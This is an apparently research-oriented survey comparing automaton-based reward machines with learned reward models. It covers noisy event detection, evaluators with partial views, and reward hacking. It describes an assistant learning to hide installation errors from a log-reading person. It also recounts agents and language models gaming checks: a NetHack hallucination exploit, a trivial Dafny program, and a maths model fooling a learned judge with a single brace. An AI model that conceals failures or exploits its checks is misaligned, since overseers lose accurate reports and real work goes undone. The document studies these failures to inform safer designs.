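Li and colleagues split the problem in two, although a recurrent network could in principle learn to solve all of it from observations and rewards. One module estimates the machine state, and the policy chooses an action from that estimate and the history. They compare three versions of the module that estimates the state.

The simplest method treats the detector's output as correct. At each step, it takes the most likely set of events and updates the machine's state to match. One false detection puts the machine in the wrong state, and every later estimate builds on that error.

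The next version keeps a belief over machine states and updates it as though each detection were independent evidence. It computes the new probability of a machine state by adding up the probabilities of every combination of previous state and events that leads to it, essentially as Dewidar and Umili's neural reward machines do.

The last version predicts the machine state directly from the whole history, without first detecting events. One way to build it is to train a recurrent network on recorded episodes labelled with the true machine state at every step. The network can then learn which errors tend to occur together.

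If the underlying model is perfect and the agent sees the full environment state, all three methods give the right answer. When part of the state is hidden, only prediction from the whole history is sure to be able to give it. Trusting the detector fails because it can't express a 50% chance. Independent updating fails because it can't use new evidence to revise its belief about an earlier event. Suppose an agent picks up a cup in the dark and is 50% sure that it contains coffee. In the next room it sees that the cup is empty. The probability of "has coffee" should fall to zero, but the update leaves it at 50% because no event has just occurred that would move the machine out of that state.

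### Digging twice in the same place

The paper's running example is a robot that earns a reward of 1 for digging up gold and delivering it to a depot. The four cells in the rightmost column of its grid contain gold, and two cells nearer the depot contain iron pyrite, which is worthless. The robot can't tell the metals apart. It has only a rough belief about each cell, such as a 0.3 chance that one of them contains gold.

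Suppose the robot digs in that cell k times. Independent updating treats each dig as a new draw with a 0.7 chance of failure, so the probability that every dig has failed is 0.7ᵏ, and the belief in having gold is 1 − 0.7ᵏ:

| Digs in the same cell | Belief with independent updates | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.30 |

The cell either contains gold or it doesn't, so digging there again gives the agent no new information. Using the formula here wrongly treats ten checks of the same uncertain fact as checks of ten independent facts. The formula would be correct for ten different cells with independent contents.

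In this small grid, an easy fix is to update the belief only on the first dig in each cell. Li and colleagues use this rule as their stand-in for prediction from history. It doesn't extend to camera images, because two views of the same cup are never identical, so someone would have to decide how similar two views must be to count as one piece of evidence.

### Reversing through red lights

The other tests used three harder environments. In the first, a car has to collect a package and return home, passing a traffic light on the way. It has only a forward-facing camera, so it can't see the light if it reverses through the junction. The penalty for running a red light arrives only when the car gets home. In the second, a cleaning robot starts in the hallway and has to leave the kitchen with the dishes washed, the stove wiped and the rubbish emptied. Each chore is already done with probability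 1/3, but the robot can't tell until it enters the kitchen. In the third, a simulated robot car has to touch a pillar of a named colour, out of 18 possible colours, and then enter a portal.

The researchers trained the detectors and the history-based predictor on 2,000 labelled episodes per environment. This is what the agents learned to do:

| Task | Trust the detector | Assume independent errors | Predict from the history |
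|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | Digs up pyrite and heads for the depot | Digs repeatedly in the same cells | Digs in several cells |
| Traffic light | Reverses through the junction, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Does the chores | Wanders around outside the kitchen | Does the chores |
| Coloured pillars | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The car reverses because the agent treats its most likely guess as fact. The light is red less than half the time, so the most likely guess is always that the car has done nothing wrong, and the machine never registers a violation. An agent that instead keeps the probability of a violation learns to avoid the manoeuvre.

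The kitchen task gives the opposite result. Independent updating gives each chore a new 1/3 chance of being done at every step, so after t steps the agent's belief that a particular chore is done is 1 − (2/3)ᵗ. After ten steps that is 98%, and its belief that all three are done is about 95%, so it has no reason to go into the kitchen. The true probability that all three are done is 1/27, or about 4%. The agent that trusts its detector rounds 1/3 down to "not done". This is often wrong, but it sends the agent into the kitchen, where it can check. Rounding is safe when the rounded guess is the cautious one, which it was not in the traffic task.

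With the coloured pillars, only the history-based predictor tracked the machine state accurately on randomly generated episodes, yet all three agents did well. The detector's output was least certain when the car was at the edge of the distance that counts as touching, and a trained agent can reduce that uncertainty by driving closer.

Averaged over eight runs, the agents with history-based prediction did nearly as well as agents that saw the true events. Recurrent agents without the machine made little progress anywhere, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because they also lacked the labelled episodes. Needing those labels is the main drawback of the best method. A coffee detector can be reused with any machine that has coffee as an event, but a network that predicts the state of one particular machine is useful only for that task, and it may do badly on transitions that are rare in its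 training data.

Li and colleagues also tried GPT-4o as a detector in the traffic task, with no special training. It was nearly as accurate as the detector they had trained, at least on recorded episodes from a random policy. They did not use it to train an agent. Newer models would presumably interpret the image more accurately, but no detector can get the state of a light from an image if the light is behind the camera.

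### A false belief is not a false reward

In all of these experiments, the agent received the true reward during training. Robots that delivered pyrite or left the kitchen dirty earned nothing. They failed because they acted on a wrong estimate of the machine state, not because they exploited a badly written objective.

The true rewards didn't correct the policies, even though most also had a memory of past observations and could in principle have learned to ignore the bad estimate. This is probably because the estimate groups together histories that should be separate. If "has gold" covers both real gold and pyrite, heading for the depot is worthwhile on average, and the agent has to discover for itself which cases are which. In the traffic task, the penalty also comes long after the offence, when the agent estimates that there was none.

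*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) also uses the detector's output to determine the reward, because true rewards are often unavailable outside simulators. The method trains a labelling function on a fixed set of labelled trajectories. The agent can then follow any reward machine that uses the events this function detects, calculating both the machine state and the reward from the learned labels. Judged by the true labels, the agents reliably carried out tasks in an image-based gridworld and with a simulated robot, including behaviour that never appeared in the labelled data. Methods that tried to learn the link between whole instructions and behaviour from the same data failed.

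This is a practical advantage, since one modest dataset serves many tasks. But the agent now learns the task as the detector labels it, and training gives no sign of where that differs from the real task. If the detector labels pyrite as gold, delivering pyrite earns a reward of 1, and more training only makes the agent better at delivering it. If the reward came from independently updated beliefs, the robot could dig ten times in the 0.3 cell and receive a reward of about 0.97 for a delivery that is worth 0.3 on average. The arithmetic is the same as before, but the error is now in the agent's objective instead of its memory, so optimising that objective can lead to reward hacking.

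### Learning the machine from noisy events

The methods above need a correct reward machine. Prob-IRM, the system in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, also learns the machine, using event detections that may be wrong.

It starts from a simple model of each sensor. Suppose a coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee, and 2 of the 108 cells in the office have coffee. When the sensor fires, Bayes' rule gives

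0.99 × 2/108 ÷ (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65.

Because coffee is rare, even a very good sensor's report of coffee has a 35% chance of being a false alarm. Every step of an episode then has a probability for each event.

The program turns each of these uncertain traces into ten definite ones by flipping a weighted coin for every event at every step. Whether each episode ended in success, ended in failure or didn't end is known for certain, so the program labels the ten traces with that outcome. A logic-based learner called ILASP then searches for the machine with the lowest total of length plus penalties for the traces it gets wrong. The penalty is larger for traces that occur more often. A trace that exists only because of an unlucky coin flip therefore adds little to the total, and the learner can get it wrong instead of adding states to explain it. The exact methods in earlier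 sections would have to explain every trace.

Meanwhile the agent trains on the current machine, using independently updated beliefs. When those beliefs disagree too much with how episodes ended, the program learns a new machine and adopts it only if it scores better. The program also adds artificial traces generated from the old machine, because a trained agent repeats the same few routes and the learner might otherwise treat a rare but valid route as noise.

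The tests used three confidence levels, 100%, 90% and 80%. At 80%, four in five of the events that the sensor reports really happened. By the calculation above, a coffee sensor would have to be right about 99.5% of the time to reach that level, so it is less noisy than it may sound. In the main experiments, only the sensors for the first thing the agent needed were noisy.

| Task | Prob-IRM | Learner that ignores noise | Recurrent network |
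|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver coffee | Matches a handcrafted machine | Good without noise, poor with it | Never consistent |
| Deliver coffee and mail | Matches a handcrafted machine | Good without noise, poor with it | Fails |
| Visit four places in order | Succeeds, but weaker at 80% | Good without noise, fails with it | Fails |
| Touch three coloured balls in order | Close to a handcrafted machine | Good without noise, poor with it | Succeeds slowly |
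| Touch four coloured balls in order | Succeeds | Times out even without noise | Fails |

Prob-IRM usually took longer than an agent with a handcrafted machine because it had to find the machine first. The weak result at 80% on the four places came from one difficult set of maps. The time-out in the last row may be due to the test's design, since the researchers gave the noise-blind learner many contradictory traces at once, while its original version handled them one at a time.

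In one test with noise on all the relevant sensors, Prob-IRM beat the handcrafted machine. Training episodes stop once the agent is at least 50% sure that the task is over. With the handcrafted machine for the coffee task, every step adds a small chance that the sensors have mistakenly detected coffee and then the office, and over a long episode these chances add up until the episode ends too early. They happened to add up more slowly with the learned machine. A machine that describes the task perfectly is therefore not always the best one to use when event detection is unreliable.

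A more realistic test replaced the simulated sensors with classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. Some of these classifiers were fairly poor. Prob-IRM did only slightly worse than the handcrafted machine, but neither reached the best performance.

### Where Prob-IRM breaks down

The method fails on longer tasks. With sensors at 80% confidence, it performed well on sequences of up to three places, but performance began to fall at four and collapsed at five. If each necessary detection is right 80% of the time, all three are right in 51% of episodes and all five in only 33%. These figures don't include false alarms elsewhere. Longer tasks also take more computing time. At 80% confidence with four places, learning the machine took 27% of the total running time on average and 75% in the worst case.

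Prob-IRM also makes the mistake from the gold mine example, treating repeated readings as independent evidence. If the agent pushes against a wall in the coffee cell and gets the same reading three times, its belief that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 to 0.96. The paper reports little practical effect from this, perhaps because the simulated sensors' errors seem to be independent from one reading to the next, so each reading does add evidence. Repeated readings would add none if the sensor kept making the same error, such as a camera that always mistakes an empty brown mug for a full one.

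This matters more here than in the 2024 experiments, because the agent's reward comes from its beliefs. The reward for a step is the increase in the probability of success minus the increase in the probability of failure. If a visit to the office raises the probability of "done" from 0 to 0.65, the agent earns 0.65. The true outcome is used to label the traces and to help decide when to learn a new machine, but the agent never receives it as a reward. An agent that raised its belief too much at the coffee cell would earn more for the same delivery. Learning a new machine would not fix this, because the error is in how the agent updates its beliefs.

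Prob-IRM's strongest assumption is that someone always knows whether the episode succeeded. The paper suggests a human supervisor who can judge this accurately. Unlike history-based prediction, Prob-IRM therefore doesn't need true labels for events, but it does need them for outcomes. That is reasonable for a coffee delivery, where the recipient can look in the cup, but in many other tasks the supervisor can't see the outcome.

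### When the person judging cannot see everything

Learned reward models have the same weakness, but it lies with the people who compare episodes. The usual theory assumes that these people see everything that happened. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what the agent learns when the people comparing episodes don't see everything.

In this model, the agent sees the full state, while the person sees only some observations of each episode. The person uses these observations to form a belief about what happened, and tends to prefer the episode with the higher expected return under that belief. With unlimited data, ordinary training on such comparisons recovers how good each episode looks to the person rather than how good it is. The agent therefore ends up maximising J_obs(π), the expected return of policy π as it appears to the person, instead of J(π),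 its true expected return.

In one of their examples, an assistant installs software while a person reads the log. The assistant can suppress error messages by adding a few characters to a command. A successful installation looks the same either way, but a failed one then leaves nothing in the log, as if the assistant had never tried.

In an invented example, a successful installation is worth 4, a visible failure −1, a hidden failure −3 and no attempt 0, and half of all attempts fail. When the log is empty, the person thinks the probability that the assistant has hidden a failure is h.

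| What the assistant does | True value | How it looks if h = 0.1 | How it looks if h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.3 | −1.5 |
| Installs and shows errors | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0.5 | 1.85 | 1.25 |

If the person is trusting, hiding errors looks best, so training teaches the assistant to hide them. The switch comes at h = 1/3. When Lang and colleagues simulated their own version, the agent's behaviour changed exactly where the theory predicted.

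Too much suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose a successful installation normally leaves nothing in the log, and the person tends to assume that an empty log means the assistant never attempted it. The assistant then learns to prove that it did the work by printing pages of detail that the person would rather not read.

Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, and prove that one or the other must occur whenever the policy that looks best is not truly the best, provided that the observations are a fixed function of the state and the truly best policy doesn't look equally good. The argument is short. Let E⁺(π) be the average amount by which the person overrates a policy's episodes, and E⁻(π) the average amount by which the person underrates them. Then

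J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π).

The policy that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so the left side is larger. This means that either E⁺ has gone up or E⁻ has gone down. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point, that a worse policy can look best only if errors in evaluation favour it by at least as much as it loses in true return. In the table, hiding errors lowers true return by 1 and gains 1.35 from the trusting person's mistakes.

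These are toy models with simulated people, but similar things have happened in practice. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a simulated robot hand from 2017 that was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes gave it credit when it was only positioned between the ball and the camera. The paper also cites experiments by Wen and colleagues, in which language models led people with limited time or expertise to think that answers and programs were better than they were. Those people could see everything they were judging but couldn't check it all.

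### Correcting for what the evaluator believed

If engineers knew what the person believed the robot had done, they could apply the feedback to that behaviour instead of the actual one. Praise for the robot hand would then count as praise for grasping, even though the hand had not grasped the object.

Lang and colleagues tested this idea in four versions of their software examples, giving the learning program the simulated person's exact beliefs. Ordinary training produced the wrong policy in all four. The corrected training produced the right policy in three of the four, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck.

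In the remaining failure, the assistant still hid errors. No amount of feedback can fix this, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. If the person thinks the two cases are equally likely, values of 4 for both explain the feedback as well as −2 for an open success and 10 for one with errors suppressed. A program that learns the second pair will hide errors. In the earlier spilled coffee example, demonstrations similarly fixed only the average of two rewards, though the ambiguity came from the environment rather than the person's view.

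Knowing anyone's exact beliefs is also unrealistic. Small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, but this holds only when there is no such gap. Lang and Forré suggest describing beliefs with a limited set of features, such as "the ball is in the hand", instead of probabilities for every possible course of events. The gap closes if the person's beliefs about different observations vary enough to separate all the combinations of features that can occur. Lang and Forré propose using large pretrained models to represent these beliefs, but haven't tested this. A less elegant option is to inspect some episodes fully and combine those judgements with the ones made without full inspection.

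### Where the uncertainty ends up

In the gold mine, the agent knows less than whoever calculates the reward. It can be wrong about its progress, but it can't gain reward by being wrong, since the true reward doesn't depend on what it believes. With the hidden error messages, the agent knows more than the person judging it and can exploit whatever that person can't see. For safety, this difference seems to matter more than whether the objective is an automaton or a neural network. A reward machine run on its own detector's labels can be exploited in the same way, because the agent may be able to tell pyrite from gold when the detector can't.

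A reward machine makes the uncertainty easier to find. The uncertainty is tied to named events, so an engineer can measure how often the coffee detector is wrong and inspect the agent's belief about which of two or three states the machine is in. The rule that an empty-handed visit earns nothing stays the same however bad the camera is. A learned reward model mixes the evaluator's mistakes with their values. The comparisons record only which episode someone preferred, so a preference for a clean log looks the same whether the person likes clean logs or didn't know about the errors.

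The advantage is smaller when the event detector is trained on human labels. People labelling "ball grasped" from the 2017 video would have made the same mistake as the people who praised the hand, and the detector would have learned it. But the mistake would concern only one event, and a touch sensor in the hand could correct it without new human judgements of the robot's behaviour.

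## Does an automaton objective reduce reward hacking?

Someone who writes an objective as an automaton can leave out an event, build a faulty detector, send a transition to the wrong state or put the wrong reward on an arrow. Each of these errors has a counterpart in a learned reward model:

| Error | In the coffee machine | In a learned reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Missing event | Nobody defined "coffee spilled", so the machine pays for an empty cup | No comparison showed a spill, so the score for one is a guess |
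| Faulty detector | "Coffee picked up" fires at an empty cup | The network, or a person who labelled its data, takes an empty cup for a full one |
| Wrong transition | A second coffee sends the machine back to "no coffee yet" | The network loses track of the coffee, or never learned that order matters |
| Wrong reward | Fetching coffee earns too much compared with delivering it | The same, because comparisons can get the order of outcomes right and the gaps between them wrong |

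An engineer can find some of these errors much faster in an automaton. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites reward machines as a prominent example of a reward with explicit logic. The coffee machine has two working states and two events. Either event, both or neither can occur at each step, so there are eight combinations of state and events. Checking the next state and the reward for all eight covers every possible trace. But the number of combinations doubles with each new event, and people make many mistakes when they check specifications by eye, so larger machines need a program to check them.

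The machine also applies fixed rules rather than extrapolating from examples. A neural network gives a score to every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data, and nobody can list the ones it scores too high. The coffee machine applies the same eight rules whether a trace has three steps or a million. Those rules may be wrong for a situation the designer never imagined, but they will be wrong in the same way every time.

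The main argument against automata is that they can miss requirements nobody states. In the full office gridworld, the agent must not step on decorations. If the designer forgets to define an event for this, the agent may take the shortest route across them, and checking every transition in the automaton will not reveal the problem. People comparing recordings of the agent would probably notice the damage and prefer the other recording, even if they had never thought about decorations. A learned reward model can then learn the requirement from these preferences without anyone stating it.

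### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies in the same order. Outside these two uninteresting cases, a proxy that leaves out some detail can therefore mislead.

The proof is simplest for policies that can remember the past. If the pair is unhackable and neither reward is constant, then some policy is best under both rewards and some policy is worst under both. An agent can toss a weighted coin at the start of the episode, then follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both returns rise linearly from their lowest value to their highest.

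Any other policy π has the same true return as the mixture with λ = α, for some α, and the same proxy return as the mixture with λ = β, for some β. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them does better than π under one reward and worse under the other, so the pair of rewards is hackable. If the pair is unhackable, then α equals β for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

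Here is the argument at work in the corridor, for a machine that pays 0.2 for the first coffee and 1 for the delivery:

| Policy | True return | Return from the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Never fetch coffee | 0 | 0 |
| Fetch coffee and keep it | 0 | 0.2 |
| Deliver one time in ten, otherwise never fetch coffee | 0.081 | 0.101 |
| Always deliver | 0.81 | 1.01 |

The machine ranks a policy of keeping the coffee above a policy of delivering it one time in ten, and the true reward ranks them in the opposite order. The pair of rewards is therefore hackable. Both rewards still have the same best policy, so an agent that learns to optimise this machine fully will do no harm.

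The mixture argument doesn't work for stationary policies, because their actions can't depend on the coin toss. Skalse and colleagues use a different proof for these. It covers any set of policies with "volume", meaning that one can change every action probability slightly in any direction and stay within the set. The policies with close to the best proxy return form such a set, and so do the nearly deterministic ones. Considering only policies that do well on the proxy therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

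### Does the theorem cover reward machines?

The theorem requires a finite environment and Markovian rewards, and a reward machine meets both conditions on the product process. If the true objective and the proxy are different machines, the process has to record the states of both. The theorem applies to the stationary policies of this larger process once any unreachable states are removed.

An agent trained on the proxy normally sees only the proxy's machine state. If only the true machine tracks spills, the agent may be unable to act differently before and after one. Its stationary policies then have no volume in the larger process's policy space, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

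The coin-toss argument covers agents with memory. It relies mainly on the fact that a mixture's return is the weighted average of the two policies' returns. This holds for reward machines, for the probability of satisfying a temporal logic formula, and for learned reward models that read whole episodes, so the result applies to all three. It also applies when a safety automaton blocks certain actions, because a mixture of two policies that obey a rule also obeys the rule. But blocking those actions may remove the most harmful policies, which is often more useful than making the proxy unhackable.

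The exception is a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic policies on the product process. For any true reward, such a set has a non-trivial unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward, provided at least two of the policies behave differently. But there may be little room for simplification. Skalse and colleagues found that in an environment with two states and two actions, which has four deterministic policies, Markovian rewards could produce 12 of the 24 possible orderings of the policies. In each of these, a simplified reward could tie only one pair of policies without tying all four.

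Most reward machines describe a narrow task. Skalse and colleagues point out that a narrow reward will always be hackable if it is treated as a proxy for everything someone cares about. The theorem is a good reason not to call any automaton unhackable, but training could still find the bad policies much more often with one type of reward, automaton or neural network, than with the other.

### A bonus for fetching coffee

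Designers often add small rewards for progress, and these are easy to get wrong. Suppose the machine pays 0.2 for every coffee pickup as well as 1 for the delivery, and a pickup counts each time the agent enters C from S. With γ = 0.9, going straight to the office with the coffee earns 0.2 + 0.81 = 1.01. Walking back and forth between S and C forever earns

0.2 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 0.2 / 0.19 ≈ 1.05,

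so the best policy never delivers anything. (With the original labelling function, which reports coffee at every step that ends in C, the agent could simply push against the end wall and earn 2.)

Endless pickups yield a higher return than delivery whenever the bonus is above 1 − γ², which is 0.19 for γ = 0.9 and about 0.02 for γ = 0.99. A bonus of 0.1 is therefore safe at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.99 the same machine rewards endless pickups more than delivery.

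Agents have found similar loops in real games. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems. One concerns CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared, and scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race. In a StarCraft II benchmark, agents rewarded for damaging enemy shields, which regenerate, learned to let the shields recover so that they could damage them again.

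In each case the agent was rewarded repeatedly for something that should have counted once. A reward machine can fix this by giving the 0.2 only on the transition from "no coffee yet" to "has coffee". Endless pickups then earn 0.2 in total, while delivery still earns 1.01. A Markovian reward over cells can't distinguish the first pickup from later ones, so here the machine's memory prevents the hack.

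The fix fails if the agent can pour the coffee away and return the machine to "no coffee yet", because it can then collect the bonus again, as in the Meta-World loop of grasping and releasing an object. Potential-based shaping cancels this gain, as it did for picking up and dropping a key. It also stops the agent from profiting by keeping the coffee. Give "has coffee" a potential of 0.222 and the other states a potential of 0. The shaping rewards are then:

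- 0.9 × 0.222 = 0.2 for picking up the coffee
- 0.9 × 0.222 − 0.222 = −0.022 for each further step with the coffee
- −0.222 for delivering it, on top of the reward of 1.

Holding the coffee forever therefore earns 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. Delivery earns 0.2 − 0.02 + 0.63 = 0.81, the same as without the bonus. But shaping protects only against mistakes in the bonus, so if the reward of 1 is for the wrong event, the shaped machine still rewards that event.

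Rewards can also be wrong without creating a loop. In another of Skalse and colleagues' examples, a cleaning robot earns 1 for each room it cleans, but its owner values the attic at 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at 3. The robot earns more for cleaning the attic and bedroom than for cleaning the kitchen alone, although the owner would rather have the kitchen cleaned. If the kitchen were worth only 2 to the owner, equal rewards would never reverse the owner's ranking. The lava example failed for a similar reason, because the balance between its rewards worked on one map but not on another.

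### Detectors that fire for the wrong reason

A machine with correct transitions and rewards can still reward an event that didn't happen. The NetHack Learning Environment, based on a dungeon game, includes a task in which the agent must find a character called the Oracle several levels down. A program checks whether the Oracle's symbol is next to the agent. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that passed this check 40% of the time without leaving the first level. It had learned to kill and eat a yellow mould, which causes hallucinations that make every monster's symbol change at random. When a monster next to the agent took on the Oracle's symbol, the check passed.

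In another case, an agent learning to play Minecraft earned rewards for obtaining items. It learned that clicking on an item in the recipe book and quickly closing the inventory made the item appear there without being crafted. The agent couldn't use these phantom items. The researchers suspected that this was the main reason it failed to learn even the steps for making a pickaxe, which requires a real crafting table.

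Both detectors were ordinary program code, not neural networks. Someone reading the code would have thought the test sensible and needed unusual knowledge of the game to see the flaw. Earlier agents had not found the NetHack exploit either, so a detector that works well with one agent may fail with a more capable one.

These errors are at least easy to repair once someone finds them. The game doesn't count a phantom item as crafted, so a designer could replace "item in inventory" with "item crafted" without changing the rest of the machine. A learned reward model with the same flaw would need new training data, and retraining could change its scores elsewhere. This kind of repair doesn't fix a detector that is itself a neural network, which may have many such flaws. It also doesn't help when the reward is correct but the agent has a false belief about an event.

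### Objectives that are too easy to satisfy

Program verification is a useful test of what happens when the checking is exact but the objective is incomplete. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a language model to write programs in Dafny. Each program has a contract, which sets conditions on its inputs and outputs, and a verifier tries to prove that the program meets them. The model earned full reward if the proof succeeded and partial reward if the code only compiled.

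During training, the average reward on validation tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581, then fell to 0.539 while the reward on training tasks reached 0.752. Tan interprets this as overfitting. Tan then inspected the outputs for the five validation prompts logged during training. In one task, about packing cowbells into boxes, the contract required only that the result be at least zero. The model's program always returned 0, and the verifier correctly accepted it.

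Another contract contained a helper function that already calculated the answer, and the model's program called it. The program gives the right answer, so this is cheating only in the sense that the model was supposed to practice writing the calculation itself. Five prompts are far too few to show how much of the 0.581 reward came from weak contracts. When Tan filtered out tasks with unfaithful, revealing or trivial contracts and trained again, the best validation reward was only 0.247. Weak contracts may explain much of the difference, but the filter also removed easy tasks, and the new run drew on more sources and used a different output format.

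A contract of this kind relates a program's inputs to its final output and tracks no events along the way, so it is not an automaton. But an automaton can be too easy to satisfy in the same way. Suppose a designer rewards an agent for satisfying "always (coffee implies eventually office)" by the end of the episode. An agent that never fetches coffee satisfies this formula. Of the 32 possible five-move walks, 16 satisfy it, compared with nine that deliver coffee. The random success rate that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues calculate for each candidate specification would therefore be a useful warning sign here too.

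*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on the reverse task of writing contracts for existing programs. A model can always give the trivial contract "ensures true", which holds for any program. The reward has four parts: 0.05 for output in the right format, 0.15 if it compiles, 0.30 if the verifier proves it, and up to 0.50 for ruling out wrong outputs. A trivial contract would therefore earn 0.50, while a serious attempt that the verifier could not prove would earn 0.20. Training could easily settle on trivial contracts, so *SpecRL* gave them a reward of zero.

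They measured the last part using input-output pairs that the program could never produce. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, one such pair is the input [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] with the output 100. In tests with a small model, removing this part of the reward lowered the average share of wrong outputs that the contracts ruled out from 22.2% to 19.1%. Removing the reward for a proof instead raised the share to 29.4%, but fewer contracts were provable than before reinforcement learning began. A contract that rejects every output, including the correct one, would score perfectly if only wrong outputs counted. The researchers did not separately test the penalty for trivial contracts.

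Designers could test automata in the same way, by deleting the coffee event from the trace of a good delivery and confirming that the automaton no longer gives a reward. The formula above would fail this test.

### Over-optimising a learned reward model

Suppose a learned reward model scores responses well except for one kind of gibberish, which it rates above everything else and which makes up one response in 10,000. If an agent optimises a little, by generating ten responses and keeping the one with the highest score, its responses will improve and only about 0.1% of them will be gibberish. If it optimises much harder, by choosing from 100,000 responses, it will almost always pick gibberish.

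Researchers call this over-optimisation. Leo Gao and colleagues measured it in 2023, using a large reward model in place of human judges. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that the true reward in their study first rose roughly with the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the trained policy and the original one, then fell. This divergence measures how far training has changed the policy's behaviour.

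A reward model's errors matter when they favour behaviour that the agent can produce, so true reward does not always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that scores everything too high by the same amount. Picking the response with the highest score is then safe.

Aouad and colleagues worked out how the gain depends on the amount of training data. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and people have made M comparisons. The improvement in true reward is then at most

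σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1, this limit is about 3.9σ for 1,000 comparisons and 5.4σ for a million, as long as K is large enough not to matter. A thousand times as much data raises the limit by less than 40%. Once K exceeds roughly ln(pM), further optimisation has no more information about people's preferences to use, and the agent risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

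The predicted pattern explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in results from reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons judged by a 70-billion-parameter model. This limit doesn't apply to a handwritten automaton, since nobody estimates its transitions from comparisons. But if its detectors are neural networks, they also learn from limited data, and an agent can exploit their errors.

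Better judges reduce reward hacking but may not eliminate it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), language models judged answers to medical and science questions. The reward from GPT-4o-mini rose sharply while scores from a stronger panel of judges levelled off. The reward from GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the panel 92% of the time before training, stayed close to the panel's scores. Wang and colleagues report that over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, sometimes within the first pass through the data.

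Automated checks that accept some wrong answers can cause the same pattern. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a language model whose reward from such a check rose while its answers became less correct. A correction based on audits of its answers reversed the trend.

### Rules and learned judges under the same training

Two recent experiments compare several kinds of checker with the same training method. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems. In some runs, handwritten rules compared its answers with the known solutions. In others, a language model also reviewed the answers the rules rejected.

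In tests on fixed sets of answers, over 99% of the answers the rules accepted were correct, but the rules also rejected about 14% of correct answers, often because of their format. Adding an ordinary language model as a judge raised the average score on maths benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3. Fine-tuning the judge made it more accurate on the fixed answers, but after about 450 training iterations, the maths model learned to fool it with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or a long string of gibberish. The training reward surged while the reward according to GPT-4o fell steeply, whereas the rules showed no sign of being hacked.

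Another learned judge, which gave a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, didn't either. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. The original judge also seemed safe during training, although simple tricks fooled it in separate tests. The researchers suspect that the maths model wasn't capable enough to find these tricks.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, looked at specific errors in a checker. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a list of access rules allowed or blocked a request. A program worked out exactly which features of the request had determined each decision, so it could score every explanation. The researchers then trained the model with deliberately flawed versions of this score and measured the result with the exact one:

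| Reward used in training | Exact score afterwards (0.731 before) |
|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| One access rule missing | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Language model identifies the cited features | 0.865 |
| 15% chance of misreading each feature | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.714 |
| Checks how many of the real reasons appear | 0.692 |
| Checks whether the cited reasons are sufficient | 0.667 and 0.639 |

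Under the last two rewards, the model padded its explanations because neither reward penalised irrelevant features. One late example named eight features when only three mattered. The missing rule did no measurable harm, apparently because the flawed score still ranked most explanations correctly. The language model also did no measurable harm in its only run. In this experiment, the results depended more on whether a checker gave too high a score to behaviour the model could easily produce than on whether the checker was made of rules or a neural network.

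When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with other software and models, rewarding sufficient reasons again did damage in all ten runs, though in three the effect was within the margin of error. The loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally, and they could not explain the difference. The missing rule did no harm, but that is also weak evidence about what happens when a reward machine leaves out an event. The model was only explaining decisions, so the omission gave it no shortcut, whereas a robot whose reward machine ignores spills can save time by carrying its coffee carelessly.

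### The missing experiment

Neither experiment uses an automaton that tracks events over time. No published study seems to have trained agents on an automaton and on a learned reward model for the same history-dependent task, with equal optimisation pressure on both. The comparisons in earlier sections mostly measured how quickly agents learned or how well an objective matched recorded data, not what happened as optimisation increased.

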